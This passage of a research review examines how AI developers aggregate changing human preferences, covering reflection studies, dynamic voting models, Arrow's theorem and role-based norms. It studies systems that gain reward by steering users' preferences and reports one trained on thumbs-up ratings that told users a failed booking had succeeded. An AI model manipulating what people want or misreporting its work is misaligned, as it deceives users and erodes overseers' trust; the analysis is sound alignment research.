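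Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used an AI interviewer to collect people's values instead of their judgments of particular responses. Five hundred Americans considered how ChatGPT should handle three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The interviewer helped each person describe what they would pay attention to in that situation. Participants then read about someone moving from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. The answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows point towards the values that people judged wiser and the best-supported values rank highest.

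In this procedure, people vote on which changes of mind are improvements. That makes it one of the few methods designed for people who revise their preferences. It still has the usual difficulties of voting, since one majority could judge Y wiser than X, another Z wiser than Y, and a third X wiser than Z.

Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top. These are opinions about the process, given just after it, and don't show whether anyone's values became more stable. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had defined who was an expert. If those values reflect what the women learned, this is some evidence of better-informed answers. However, an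 AI model helped phrase the values and wrote the stories of how people changed, so it could have made some values sound wiser than others.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows when AI-led reflection changes people's opinions. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

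Discussions that followed the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those that followed the video, and 0.27 higher than those that followed writing. The AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, which could favour groups that had picked up its style, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy towards those who disagreed with them.

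The timing of the changes matters more for voting. People who talked to the chatbot changed their opinions after that conversation, while people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. A vote between the two stages would have counted the chatbot users after their main change and everyone else before theirs. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and told people to look up facts themselves, so new information probably doesn't explain the chatbot users' change. The chatbot may have reminded them of considerations they already had, which is also how Zaller explains the effect of an earlier survey question.

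A chatbot told to stay neutral may still influence people. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots briefly led people to give more weight to personal interests, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people in nearly the same direction. Assigning raters to the three at random would therefore not have cancelled the effect, whereas randomising the order of two responses does cancel order effects. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they had moved, so asking raters for their impressions would not identify those it had influenced. Participants' written advice also kept words and ideas from the conversation, which could make it look more considered than it was.

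Designers can make some of this influence visible. The reflection assistant in *Why This and Not That?* (2026) tells users when it notices a pattern, such as a kind of thought they keep returning to. It asks whether they recognise the pattern and why it might have arisen, then lets them decide how to continue, whereas an ordinary assistant would change the subject without explaining why. Users gain some control over where the conversation goes, though the AI model still selects which patterns to mention.

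### Paying for reflection

Developers have to choose between immediate answers, which are quick to collect but fragile, and considered ones, which take longer and are partly hypothetical. In the apple study, people spent about 16 minutes on the dialogue and 14 minutes labelling 50 cases, so the dialogue more than doubled the time per person. At roughly that ratio, a developer who could pay 1,000 raters for immediate answers could pay about 460 to reflect first. If each rater casts one vote on a closely divided question, the margin of error grows from about 3 to 4.6 percentage points. The smaller sample is worth accepting if reflection would move the result by ten points, but not if it would move it by only one.

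A developer could estimate how reflection changes a vote by having only some raters reflect. Suppose 1,000 raters choose between A and B immediately, and 55 per cent choose A. A random 200 of them, of whom 110 chose A, then reflect and answer again. Twenty switch from A to B and four switch from B to A, which leaves A with 94 votes, a loss of eight points. The developer would estimate that 47 per cent of all 1,000 would choose A after reflection. The estimated loss has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the result is good evidence that reflection reduces support for A, but it doesn't establish that A would lose its majority.

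General statements of priorities are easier to collect, but they can be too vague to decide between two responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared such statements with ratings in the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour responses from models that other users considered strong on it. But their priorities didn't predict how their ratings varied with text measures meant to capture the same qualities, or with response length.

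Concrete requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. The study didn't ask anyone to reflect, so the gap between priorities and ratings isn't a gap between considered and impulsive preferences. But the results suggest that people should reflect on actual responses, since a person can think carefully about "helpfulness" without deciding which of two answers is more helpful.

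An even cheaper option is to have an AI model predict what each rater would say after reflection. The developer could test these predictions on people who actually reflect, such as the 200 in the example. Predictions about what people would want if they knew far more and thought far faster can't be tested, because nobody will ever be in that position.

Requiring reflection can also change who votes. If only considered answers count, people with little time or patience lose their say, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who stay. The developer would need to pay people for the extra time and compare the immediate answers of those who finish with those of the people who drop out.

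Reflection is easiest to justify when it corrects factual errors, since people who correct them by different routes should mostly reach the same answer. For questions about tone or values, the result may depend on who or what leads the reflection. No published experiment seems to have had random groups judge the same chatbot responses either immediately or after written reflection, a conversation with an AI model, or discussion with other people, and then judge them again weeks later. If all three kinds of reflection produced the same winner, and people kept their views, a developer would have good reason to prefer that winner to the immediate one. If each produced a different winner, the developer would still have to choose between them.

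## Voting rules for populations whose preferences change

A developer who keeps collecting feedback after releasing a chatbot is in effect holding a series of votes. Ordinary voting theory covers one vote at a time, so it gives no way to weigh what people like best today against how today's choice will affect them. A few researchers have extended the theory to repeated votes, mostly before anyone applied voting theory to language models.

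### A voting rule used again and again

In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia (2013) use the example of MoveOn, a campaigning organisation that had more than five million members. Its staff pick a cause, act on it quickly and then pick another. By then, the first campaign has usually changed what the members want.

A social choice Markov decision process (MDP) can model an organisation that repeatedly picks a cause while its members' preferences change. The state is the members' current preference profile, meaning how each of them ranks the causes, and the action is the cause the organisation picks. After each pick, every member keeps their ranking or moves to a new one, with probabilities that depend only on that member's current ranking and the cause picked. A reward function scores each pick, and later scores count for less. A policy assigns a winner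 to every possible profile, so it is a voting rule.

The designer chooses the reward, which need not depend on the members' preferences. In the full version of the paper, Parkes and Procaccia consider a designer who earns 1 whenever their favourite option wins and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to pick that option every time. Another designer might earn 1 only for picking a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority contests. Because a policy that earns a high reward can be a bad voting rule, Parkes and Procaccia look for the highest-earning policy that also satisfies the axioms of voting theory.

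Some axioms apply to each profile separately. The Pareto condition forbids picking an option when everybody prefers another, and Condorcet consistency requires picking a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The designer can easily impose these axioms by giving every forbidden pick a reward of minus infinity and then solving the problem in the usual way. Other axioms concern the whole rule. Non-dictatorship, for example, requires that no member's favourite wins in every profile. Parkes and Procaccia handle this by searching through possible exceptions, which finds the best policy for a known starting profile.

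The number of profiles is a practical obstacle. A hundred people can rank three options in 6¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁷⁸. Parkes and Procaccia shrink the problem by assuming that members fall into a few types, that members of one type change in the same way, and that the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking. A computer then needs to track only how many members of each type hold each ranking. For 100 people, that leaves about 97 million cases with one type and about 12 trillion with two types of 50. The method therefore suits an organisation with a handful of causes better than a chatbot that can give countless responses to every prompt.

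The axioms also allow steering. Suppose MoveOn's staff must respect Condorcet consistency but earn a reward only when their favourite option wins. When the members' majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with coal, gas and wind, there is no Condorcet winner and the axiom allows any pick. The staff would then pick whichever option was most likely to bring members round to the staff's favourite, and so steer them there without violating the axiom.

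### Adding up ratings over time

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, apply the axioms to the reward function instead of the policy. Their voters give ratings rather than rankings, and they require four things of the reward:

- If everybody rates x above y, picking x earns more than picking y.
- Whether x earns more than y depends only on the ratings of x and y.
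- It doesn't matter which voter gave which ratings.
- The order of the options stays the same if everyone's ratings are multiplied by one positive number, or if a constant is added to all of one person's ratings.

They adapt a classic result about single votes to conclude that the reward must be the sum of everyone's ratings or an increasing function of that sum. They then propose choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

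An example with identical voters shows what such a planner would do. Everyone rates x at 10 and y at 8. Choosing y leaves all ratings unchanged. Choosing x makes everyone rate everything at 4 from the next round on. Everyone rates a third option, z, at 0 today, but choosing it makes everyone rate everything at 10 from the next round on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so a rating of r in every round from now on totals 10r, and one that starts next round totals 9r.

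| Plan | Rating now | Rating in every later round | Total per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose y | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Choose x now | 10 | 4 | 10 + 36 = 46 |
| Choose z now | 0 | 10 | 0 + 90 = 90 |

If only x and y are available, the planner picks y, although everyone currently prefers x. This seems sensible, since choosing x makes everything that follows worse. If z is also available, the planner picks z, the option everyone likes least. By the voters' present ratings, choosing z once and y ever after is worth only 72, less than choosing y throughout, so the plan's advantage comes entirely from changing the voters' preferences.

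Counting how a choice changes people therefore recreates the problem it was meant to fix. A single vote picks x because it ignores those changes. A planner who counts them can avoid x but has a reason to make people easier to please, as with real-time reward in Carroll and colleagues' DR-MDPs. Giving the future more weight makes this problem worse. The planner picks x if the discount factor is below a third, y if it is between a third and 0.8, and z if it is above 0.8. Kulkarni and Neth leave open how to choose the discount factor.

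The axioms support this planner less than the theorem suggests. All four axioms, and the proof, compare options only within a single profile. A reward equal to an option's total rating minus the highest total available in that profile would also satisfy all four. Under that reward, x is worth 0 per voter, z −10 and choosing y throughout −20, so the planner picks x.

Rescaling the reward with an increasing function, as the axioms permit, can't change which option wins a single vote, but it can change which option has the highest total over many rounds. If the reward is the natural logarithm of one plus the average rating, choosing y throughout scores 22.0 and choosing z throughout scores 21.6. The same four axioms are therefore compatible with picking x, y or z. To choose between those planners, somebody has to decide how ratings given before a change in preferences compare with ratings given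 after it.

### Whether a unanimous preference should bind

Kulkarni and Neth disagree with Parkes and Procaccia about the Pareto condition. Parkes and Procaccia think it should hold at every vote. If all members prefer one choice to another, they write, "the latter choice should not be made by the organization", and they expect MoveOn's members to be outraged otherwise. Kulkarni and Neth keep the condition for the reward function but reject it for policies. They accept that it may suit sequential voting, but not a planner trying to maximise people's long-run welfare, because an option everyone prefers today may lead to a worse future.

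Each side can use the example against the other. Today everyone prefers x to both y and z, so the Pareto condition leaves only x, which has the lowest total of the three. Without the condition, the planner could choose y but chooses z, so neither position leads to y when all three options are available.

Carroll and colleagues object that the best policy in Parkes and Procaccia's model might begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if these would make people agree later. The Pareto condition would prevent that if the designer imposes it, but it protects people only when they are unanimous. If even one voter rates z above x today, the condition no longer forbids z, and among millions of users there will nearly always be such a voter. The condition is therefore weak protection against an AI company, and in a large population it would also rarely force a bad choice like x.

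The disagreement is partly about what a preference covers. If the voters rated x at 10 without knowing what it would lead to, telling them might make them prefer y, and the Pareto condition would then stop requiring x. Information settles less about z, because people might welcome an option that taught them to enjoy more things and refuse one that dulled their judgment, even if both led to ratings of 10.

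Carroll and colleagues suggest studying other ways of combining a person's earlier and later judgments, including ones that favour the worst off. Judging each plan by its worst round would select y, because its lowest rating is 8, compared with 4 for x and 0 for z. But that rule would reject a language course that people hated for a week and then valued for years.

### Rules that push towards agreement

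In *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, Boutilier and Procaccia (2012) start from a familiar voting rule and construct a way for preferences to change that makes this rule the best policy.

Boutilier and Procaccia start from the idea that many voting rules pick the option closest to unanimous support. For plurality, an option's distance from unanimity is the number of voters who would have to change their ranking. For the Borda count, each voter adds two units for every point the option loses by not being ranked first. In their model, the reward in each round is the number of people whose current favourite wins. People with a different favourite may switch to the winner, and they set the probability of switching so that the average reward lost while waiting for each voter equals that voter's distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, a voter at distance d switches in each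 round with probability (1/0.9)(1/d − 0.1).

The table applies this to the report's first example, in which 40 raters rank A over B over C, 35 rank C over B over A, and 25 rank B over C over A.

| Rule | Chance per round of coming round, if the winner is the voter's second choice | If it is the third choice | Total if A, B or C always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 940, 925, 935 |
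| Borda count | 44% | 17% | 760, 850, 790 |

Plurality is the best policy, and picks A, in a population where everyone adopts the winner as their favourite after one round, whereas the Borda count is the best policy, and picks B, where people are slower to accept options they ranked lower. This is only a weak reason to prefer the Borda count for real people, because other patterns of change would support other rules. Boutilier and Procaccia call their result a proof of concept and note that it depends on specially constructed dynamics. They also say it may be "difficult, or even impossible" to find out how real voters' preferences change.

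The reward raises the same worry as z. A convert counts as much as someone who agreed from the start, so the planner gains by changing people's minds whether or not they had good reason to change them. Agreement itself has some value in a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict, but agreement among a chatbot's users about how it should talk to them has no such value if the chatbot produced it.

### Taking turns

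Most research on repeated voting sets this problem aside and studies how to share wins fairly. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) distinguishes preferences that stay the same, preferences that change for outside reasons (wanting a meat-free restaurant on Fridays) and preferences that respond to earlier decisions (not wanting the same restaurant twice in a row). It cites Parkes and Procaccia's model as an example of the last kind. In perpetual voting, a related approach, each decision depends partly on how well earlier ones served each voter.

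Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017), in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, try to maximise the product of everyone's total ratings over time, which favours balanced outcomes. In their example, the first of two people rates option A at 3 and B at 0, the second rates A at 0 and B at 3, and both rate C at 1. In a single round, C has the highest product. Over many rounds, alternating between A and B is better, because each person then averages 1.5 per round.

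This approach doesn't require predicting how people will change, because people report new ratings in each round and the planner uses only those and earlier ratings. One of the two methods weights each person's current ratings by 1 divided by their total so far, so people who have done badly gain influence. But it doesn't adjust for changes in how people use the rating scale. If a chatbot lowers some users' expectations and they start rating every option two points higher, their totals grow faster and they lose influence, even though the gaps between their ratings haven't changed.

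Maximising the product solves one problem with comparing people's ratings, because a person who doubles all their ratings from the start doesn't change the outcome. But a person who starts doubling them halfway through can change it, because the weight based on their old, smaller ratings then applies to their new, larger ones.

### Preferences that spread between people

People also change each other's preferences. Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2023), in *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory*, model a network in which each person repeatedly combines their neighbours' rankings and uses the result to update their own. The rankings may be incomplete, since a person may not have compared every pair of options.

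One way to combine rankings is to keep every comparison that at least a set number of neighbours share, then add whatever follows logically. Suppose a person has three neighbours, who rank coal, gas and wind in the circular pattern described earlier, and keeps any comparison that at least two of them share. Two neighbours put coal above gas, two put gas above wind and two put wind above coal. Together these comparisons imply that all three options are equally good, even though each neighbour has a firm ranking.

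A profile is stable if further rounds of discussion would leave it unchanged. Riess and colleagues suggest that people's true preferences may be the stable ones, so a developer might want to wait for stability before counting the votes. But agreement tends to be stable however it came about. Under the method above, when neighbours all hold the same ranking, combining their rankings gives that ranking, whether it puts coal or wind first. Stability therefore gives no reason to trust one consensus over another.

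Riess and colleagues assume a fixed network and known rules for how people update their preferences. They also distinguish their problem from social choice, since nobody in the model makes a collective decision that could change people's preferences. To model a popular chatbot, a researcher would have to add a node that is connected to almost everyone and whose preferences come from everyone's feedback.

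### What developers would need to know

Research on AI training doesn't seem to have taken up these models. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review voting rules and other collective decision procedures that are learned from data. They list 18 open problems, whose themes range from strategic manipulation to the governance of training objectives but do not include preferences that the system itself changes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes each system by its effects on individuals' welfare, but asks how to combine preferences "once collected". Even the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, who include Procaccia, mainly uses models that draw raters' answers from one fixed population. The nearest application to AI is still the work of Carroll and colleagues, who say that earlier papers on repeated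 collective decisions mostly ignore the incentive to influence people. That criticism is fair to Kulkarni and Neth, but less fair to Freeman and colleagues, because past choices do not affect people's ratings in their model.

The gap may exist partly because the models need information that developers don't have. Parkes and Procaccia, Kulkarni and Neth, and Boutilier and Procaccia assume that the planner knows how each choice changes people, and small errors can matter. If z succeeds only some of the time and otherwise leaves people as they were, the planner should prefer y unless z's chance of success is above 44 per cent. If x does its damage only some of the time, the planner should prefer y to x unless the chance of damage is below about 6 per cent.

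Developers could estimate such chances for a few broad choices. A company deciding whether its chatbot should be supportive, neutral or challenging could randomly assign users to each style for several months and record how their preferences change. Parkes and Procaccia argue that even a rough division of people into types would improve on current practice. This is plausible for a choice like the chatbot's style, but much less so for individual responses, which are too numerous to test. The trial would also have to expose some people to the harmful style.

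Two of Parkes and Procaccia's simplifying assumptions are also doubtful. The first is that a person's next ranking depends only on the current one and the latest choice. On X, however, people's views apparently also depended on which accounts an earlier feed had led them to follow. A researcher can add such history to the state, but Parkes and Procaccia point out that a policy would then no longer be an ordinary voting rule. The second is that, for a given choice, people's rankings change independently of each other, which contradicts the starting point of Riess and colleagues.

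Comparing ratings before and after a change is harder still. The case for z depends on counting a later 10 as better than today's 8. Most RLHF data can't support that comparison, because Bradley-Terry scores capture only the gaps between responses. A reward model fitted to people who rate everything at 4 would be the same as one fitted to people who rate everything at 10. Kulkarni and Neth's fourth axiom also treats those two groups as equivalent when ranking the options, but they contribute very different amounts to the long-run total.

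Scores out of 100 record a level, but a higher score can mean that the chatbot has improved, that the user enjoys it more, or that the user expects less. A developer could have users and similar non-users score the same saved responses at the start and end of several months. If only the users' scores rose, that would suggest that using the chatbot had changed how people score. It would not show whether users had learned to appreciate good answers or to tolerate bad ones, so the developer should not count the rise as a gain in welfare without further evidence.

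## Whether the objection is specific to voting models

In many of the earlier examples, the problem arose before anyone counted votes. A rater overlooked a false claim, reacted to the format or changed their mind, and the voting rule took the resulting ranking as input. A defender of voting models could reply that critics are blaming vote counting for a fault in how developers ask questions.

### Other methods that depend on what people want

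A personal assistant that learns one user's preferences involves no voting, but it has the same problems. Alice's assistant had conflicting instructions from her, and if it was rewarded for her later satisfaction, it gained by changing her preferences. Kanwal and Tran make this point about alignment in general, arguing that satisfied preferences look the same whether a system has respected people's choices or shaped what they want. Voting even has an advantage over a single-user assistant, because random errors by many raters partly cancel out.

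Other researchers propose that AI systems maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, and they often appeal to a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the theorem assumes that each person and the AI system value a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. It also assumes that people agree about the probabilities and that the system prefers anything that everyone prefers. The system's value for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of people's values, U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x). Because the theorem starts from one fixed value function for each person, it doesn't settle which function to use when the system's choices change what people value.

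A shift in preferences that would not affect a vote can also change which option has the highest total utility. Suppose Ann values a chatty assistant at 0.9 and a terse one at 0.6, while Ben values them at 0.5 and 0.7. The chatty assistant wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If a differently worded question lowers Ann's 0.9 to 0.75, the terse one wins by 1.3 to 1.25, although neither user's ranking has changed. A developer who wanted these numbers would probably ask people about gambles, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals with that kind of question.

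Bargaining also depends on how much each party values having no deal. John Nash's 1950 solution picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Suppose option X is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben, option Y is worth 4 to each, and having no deal is worth 0 to both. X wins by 18 to 16. If Ben has got used to having no deal and now values it at 2, he gains only 1 from X and 2 from Y, so Y, which he prefers, wins by 8 to 6. Ben's low expectations help him here, whereas low expectations harmed the users of the poorly served language when a developer added up satisfaction.

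Ordinary elections have these problems too, and most people still accept the results. One explanation is that an election doesn't have to measure a preexisting popular will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. He still valued elections because they let voters remove officials. On that view, it matters less whether voters made up their minds in the booth, provided nobody rigged the process and they can vote again.

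A company could defend a vote on its chatbot's behaviour in the same way. But elections usually have rival campaigns, independent officials and fixed dates for the next vote, and paid labelling of responses typically has none of these. A company that presents the labellers' answers as the public's values also claims more than Riker thought an election could show.

A voting rule can work with any preference profile, including one made of considered preferences, so many of these faults come from how preferences are measured, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. But better measurement has limits, because the ten raters who understood both responses and still preferred a different one in each format had no hidden ranking that better questions could have revealed.

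### What the axioms assume

The case against voting models in particular concerns their axioms, the standards that Conitzer and colleagues would use to choose between rules. Intraprofile axioms apply to outcomes "one profile at a time", a phrase *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) quotes from Schmidtlein and Endriss. Interprofile axioms compare a rule's outcomes across different profiles.

| Axiom | Requirement | Profiles involved | Effect of preferences that move |
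|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | If everyone ranks A above B, B does not win | One | Everyone might rank B above A in another format |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who cast which ballot | Two, with the same ballots under different names | None |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank A and C | Two | A third option can change how people rank A and C |
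| Monotonicity | Moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes it lose | Two | Persuasion counts the same as any other support |
| Strategy-proofness | Nobody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking | Two | Someone may have no true ranking to falsify |

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the options fixed and compares profiles in which the same people have different preferences. Three voters might rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB in one profile, and BAC, CAB and BCA in another. In both, the first voter prefers A to C and the others prefer C to A, so the condition requires the collective ranking of A and C to be the same.

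Suppose that 55 of 100 raters prefer A to C when they see only those two. The developer adds B, a slightly worse version of C, and ten of A's supporters switch to C, as the attraction effect predicts. C now beats A by 55 to 45. Majority voting hasn't violated the axiom, which applies only when everyone's ranking of A and C stays the same. Yet adding B has reversed the result between A and C, which many people would expect the axiom to prevent. Replications have left doubt about how often the attraction effect occurs, so this problem may be rare.

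Monotonicity raises a different difficulty. Instant runoff violates it, as the following example shows.

| Raters | First ranking | Later ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 10 | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 26 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

At first C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A beats B by 65 to 35. After ten people move A to the top, B drops out instead, and C beats A by 51 to 49. A loses because more people ranked it first, which is clearly a fault in the voting rule if they had good reasons. But monotonicity depends only on how ballots change, not why, so even if a chatbot talked the ten into preferring A, a monotonic rule would guarantee that the change could never hurt A.

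Strategy-proofness depends most directly on the fixed-input assumption. In the earlier example with three responses, A wins under plurality with 40 first places out of 100. The 25 raters who rank B over C over A could elect C by putting it first. That would be a tactical misreport if they really prefer B, but the same ballots could be sincere if seeing the responses in another format led them to rank C first. We can't tell whether the ballots are strategic without first deciding which ranking is the true one. Strategy-proofness also concerns only misreporting by voters, so a designer who picks the format that favours C can get C elected without anyone misreporting.

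### What the impossibility theorems still prove

Strategy-proofness matters in voting theory largely because of a theorem that Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently. It covers rules that pick a single winner for every possible set of rankings and under which at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

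Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for collectively ranking three or more options can meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists them: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings, always produces a collective ranking, follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting fails to produce a ranking when majority preferences run in a circle, as with coal, gas and wind, and the Borda count violates independence.

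Both theorems are about functions that take rankings as inputs, so they hold however people arrived at those rankings. If a developer combines raters' rankings into a collective one, at least one of Arrow's conditions will fail, even if the raters made up their minds on the spot.

How useful the theorems are as guides to alignment is a separate question. In *Dictatorial profiles*, a short new proof of Arrow's theorem, Bonifacio (2026) writes that the theorem "draws its force from the reasonableness of the demands it makes incompatible". Changing preferences affect how reasonable each of those demands is.

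If preferences are constructed, it is more reasonable to demand that a rule handle every profile, meaning every combination of individual rankings. Arrow justified this demand by saying that the designer chooses the rule before knowing what people prefer. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and if their answers depend on the question, the same three people might produce several of these in one week.

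Arrow's independence condition is harder to justify when people's tastes change. In 1952 the economist Ian Little accepted that new tastes may call for a new social ordering, but saw no reason it should resemble the old one in any particular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Amartya Sen and others later argued that anyone who agrees with Little can keep Arrow's framework and drop the conditions that link one profile, or set of everyone's preferences, to another. That would allow the Borda count, which ordinary RLHF approximates, but some impossibility results would remain. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile, in which the rule must treat pairs of options alike whenever people's preferences over them follow the same pattern.

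One weakness of the condition against dictators is that it can count a mere follower as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so whatever Zelig prefers wins and he counts as a dictator. Arrow excludes this case by requiring the rule to handle every profile, including those in which Zelig disagrees with his neighbour. The reverse situation is more worrying for AI. If a company's chatbot shaped what most users wanted, the company would largely decide the result, even though no voter would be a dictator.

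The threat from strategic voting probably varies with how firmly people hold their views. A rater with no settled preference between two greetings has little reason to misreport one. An organised group that knows what it wants does have a reason to vote strategically, and could more easily win if everyone else holds their views loosely. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result therefore still matters for public consultations on contested topics, though perhaps less for routine labelling.

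Several of the well-known ways around Arrow's theorem depend on people's answers being stable. For instance, voters can grade options instead of ranking them, which works if a grade means the same thing each time. Discussion that makes preferences single-peaked also helps. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer honest discussion to persuasion by an AI system, since any process that made people agree would remove majority cycles equally well.

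### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. They call a preference a "thin" concept because it records that someone ranks one option above another but not why. People build preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty, so a developer who knows only the ranking can't reliably predict what the person would endorse in a new situation.

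They suggest modelling this in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, then weighs the values against each other where possible, then decides. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good.

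RLHF can still work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, they argue, because people usually know how to trade quality against cost in those tasks. It breaks down for a general assistant that someone uses for years. If people changed only by learning more, the developer could aim at their better-informed preferences. But people also drift, adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, and in those cases their later preferences aren't better informed than their earlier ones.

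Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want each system to follow standards suited to its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and helps people's values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. In their view, RLHF raters already judge responses roughly this way. When a company asks which response is more helpful, raters are judging the responses against a standard and may not be reporting which one they would want as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments.

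The people affected would negotiate these standards. Adding up preferences can miss what matters. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, but a negotiated rule might give copyright holders a veto. The paper doesn't reject voting altogether. It treats any way of combining answers as a practical procedure for serving some further standard, and it lists social choice among the fields that should contribute.

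### Whether agreement is any less constructed

People form agreements while negotiating them, so agreements seem at least as constructed as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Collective Constitutional AI as a step in the right direction, but that exercise's starting rules, its cut-off for including rules, and the rewriting of those rules into instructions could all have affected the result.

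The paper doesn't answer this objection directly, but its argument suggests a reply. It treats preferences as evidence of the values people construct them from, so construction isn't a defect, and it bases an agreement's authority on the fairness of the conditions under which people reached it. This seems right, though incomplete. Two people can sign a contract without misreporting anything, even if neither had its terms in mind beforehand. A vote presented as a measurement of the public's preferences is easier to discredit by showing that the public had none.

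However, the reply depends heavily on fairness. Whoever drafts the proposals, decides their order and sets what happens if talks fail can influence the terms. An agreement may be fair if everybody gains compared with a fair starting position, but the result then depends on how people value having no deal, as in Ben's case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding account, on which a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This account gives people's reasons more weight than their reactions to wording, so it would exclude a rule that passed only because of its phrasing, if someone noticed.

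They also expect people to agree on general standards more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. The evidence partly supports them, since most returning PRISM participants still endorsed their earlier statements about AI. But general statements often fail to settle particular cases, as happened with the principle about the least scary response.

Where people can't agree, developers could use the terms people would hypothetically agree to. This avoids actual negotiation but brings back the difficulty of predicting considered preferences. Negotiators who heard the same arguments in a different order might reach a different deal, so developers might have to choose among several hypothetical agreements.

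Role-based norms hold up best when an AI system influences its users' preferences. A system trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. A standard of honesty forbids this however much users like it, and whether the booking succeeded is a question of fact. The protection weakens when the standards are renegotiated, because many of the negotiators will have spent years using the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to allow only acceptable changes in its user's values, but concede that it isn't obvious how to tell which changes are acceptable.

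### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers accept the diagnosis. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preference data to revealed preference theory, the economic view that choices show what people value. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions whether a system aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) endorses role-based standards more cautiously, saying they may override preferences in some circumstances.

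*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the goodness-of-a-kind reading and adds that the training signal is fixed when the data are collected, so a released model keeps following that signal as the user and the world change. The same criticism would apply to negotiated standards that nobody revisits.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) keeps fair deliberation as the ideal but proposes that AI systems approximate it when time and computing power are limited. This makes the approach more practical, but the developer has to choose the approximation, and it is hard to check whether the result matches what people would have agreed to, because they never deliberated.

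The sharpest disagreement comes from *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper that also rejects the idea that alignment means matching preferences. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly, and that negotiation between people with harmful values may endorse those values. It therefore puts a set of non-negotiable minimum objectives first, and acknowledges that these rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. A contractualist could answer that nobody could reasonably be expected to accept standards that seriously harm them. That answer protects only the people whose objections count, who may not include outsiders or future generations. Minimum objectives would protect these groups too, but only if the people who set the objectives consider them.

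### Where each claim does most damage

The three claims don't damage every approach equally. The ratings in this table are judgments from the arguments and evidence above, not measurements.

| Approach | People construct preferences | People revise them | The AI system influences them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning one user's preferences | Moderate: the user can correct the system next time | Moderate: recent answers can replace old ones, but the user may disagree with their earlier self | Severe: the system gains by changing the person who scores it |
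| Voting on AI behaviour | Severe in close votes | Moderate: new votes can replace old ones | Severe if users vote after using the system |
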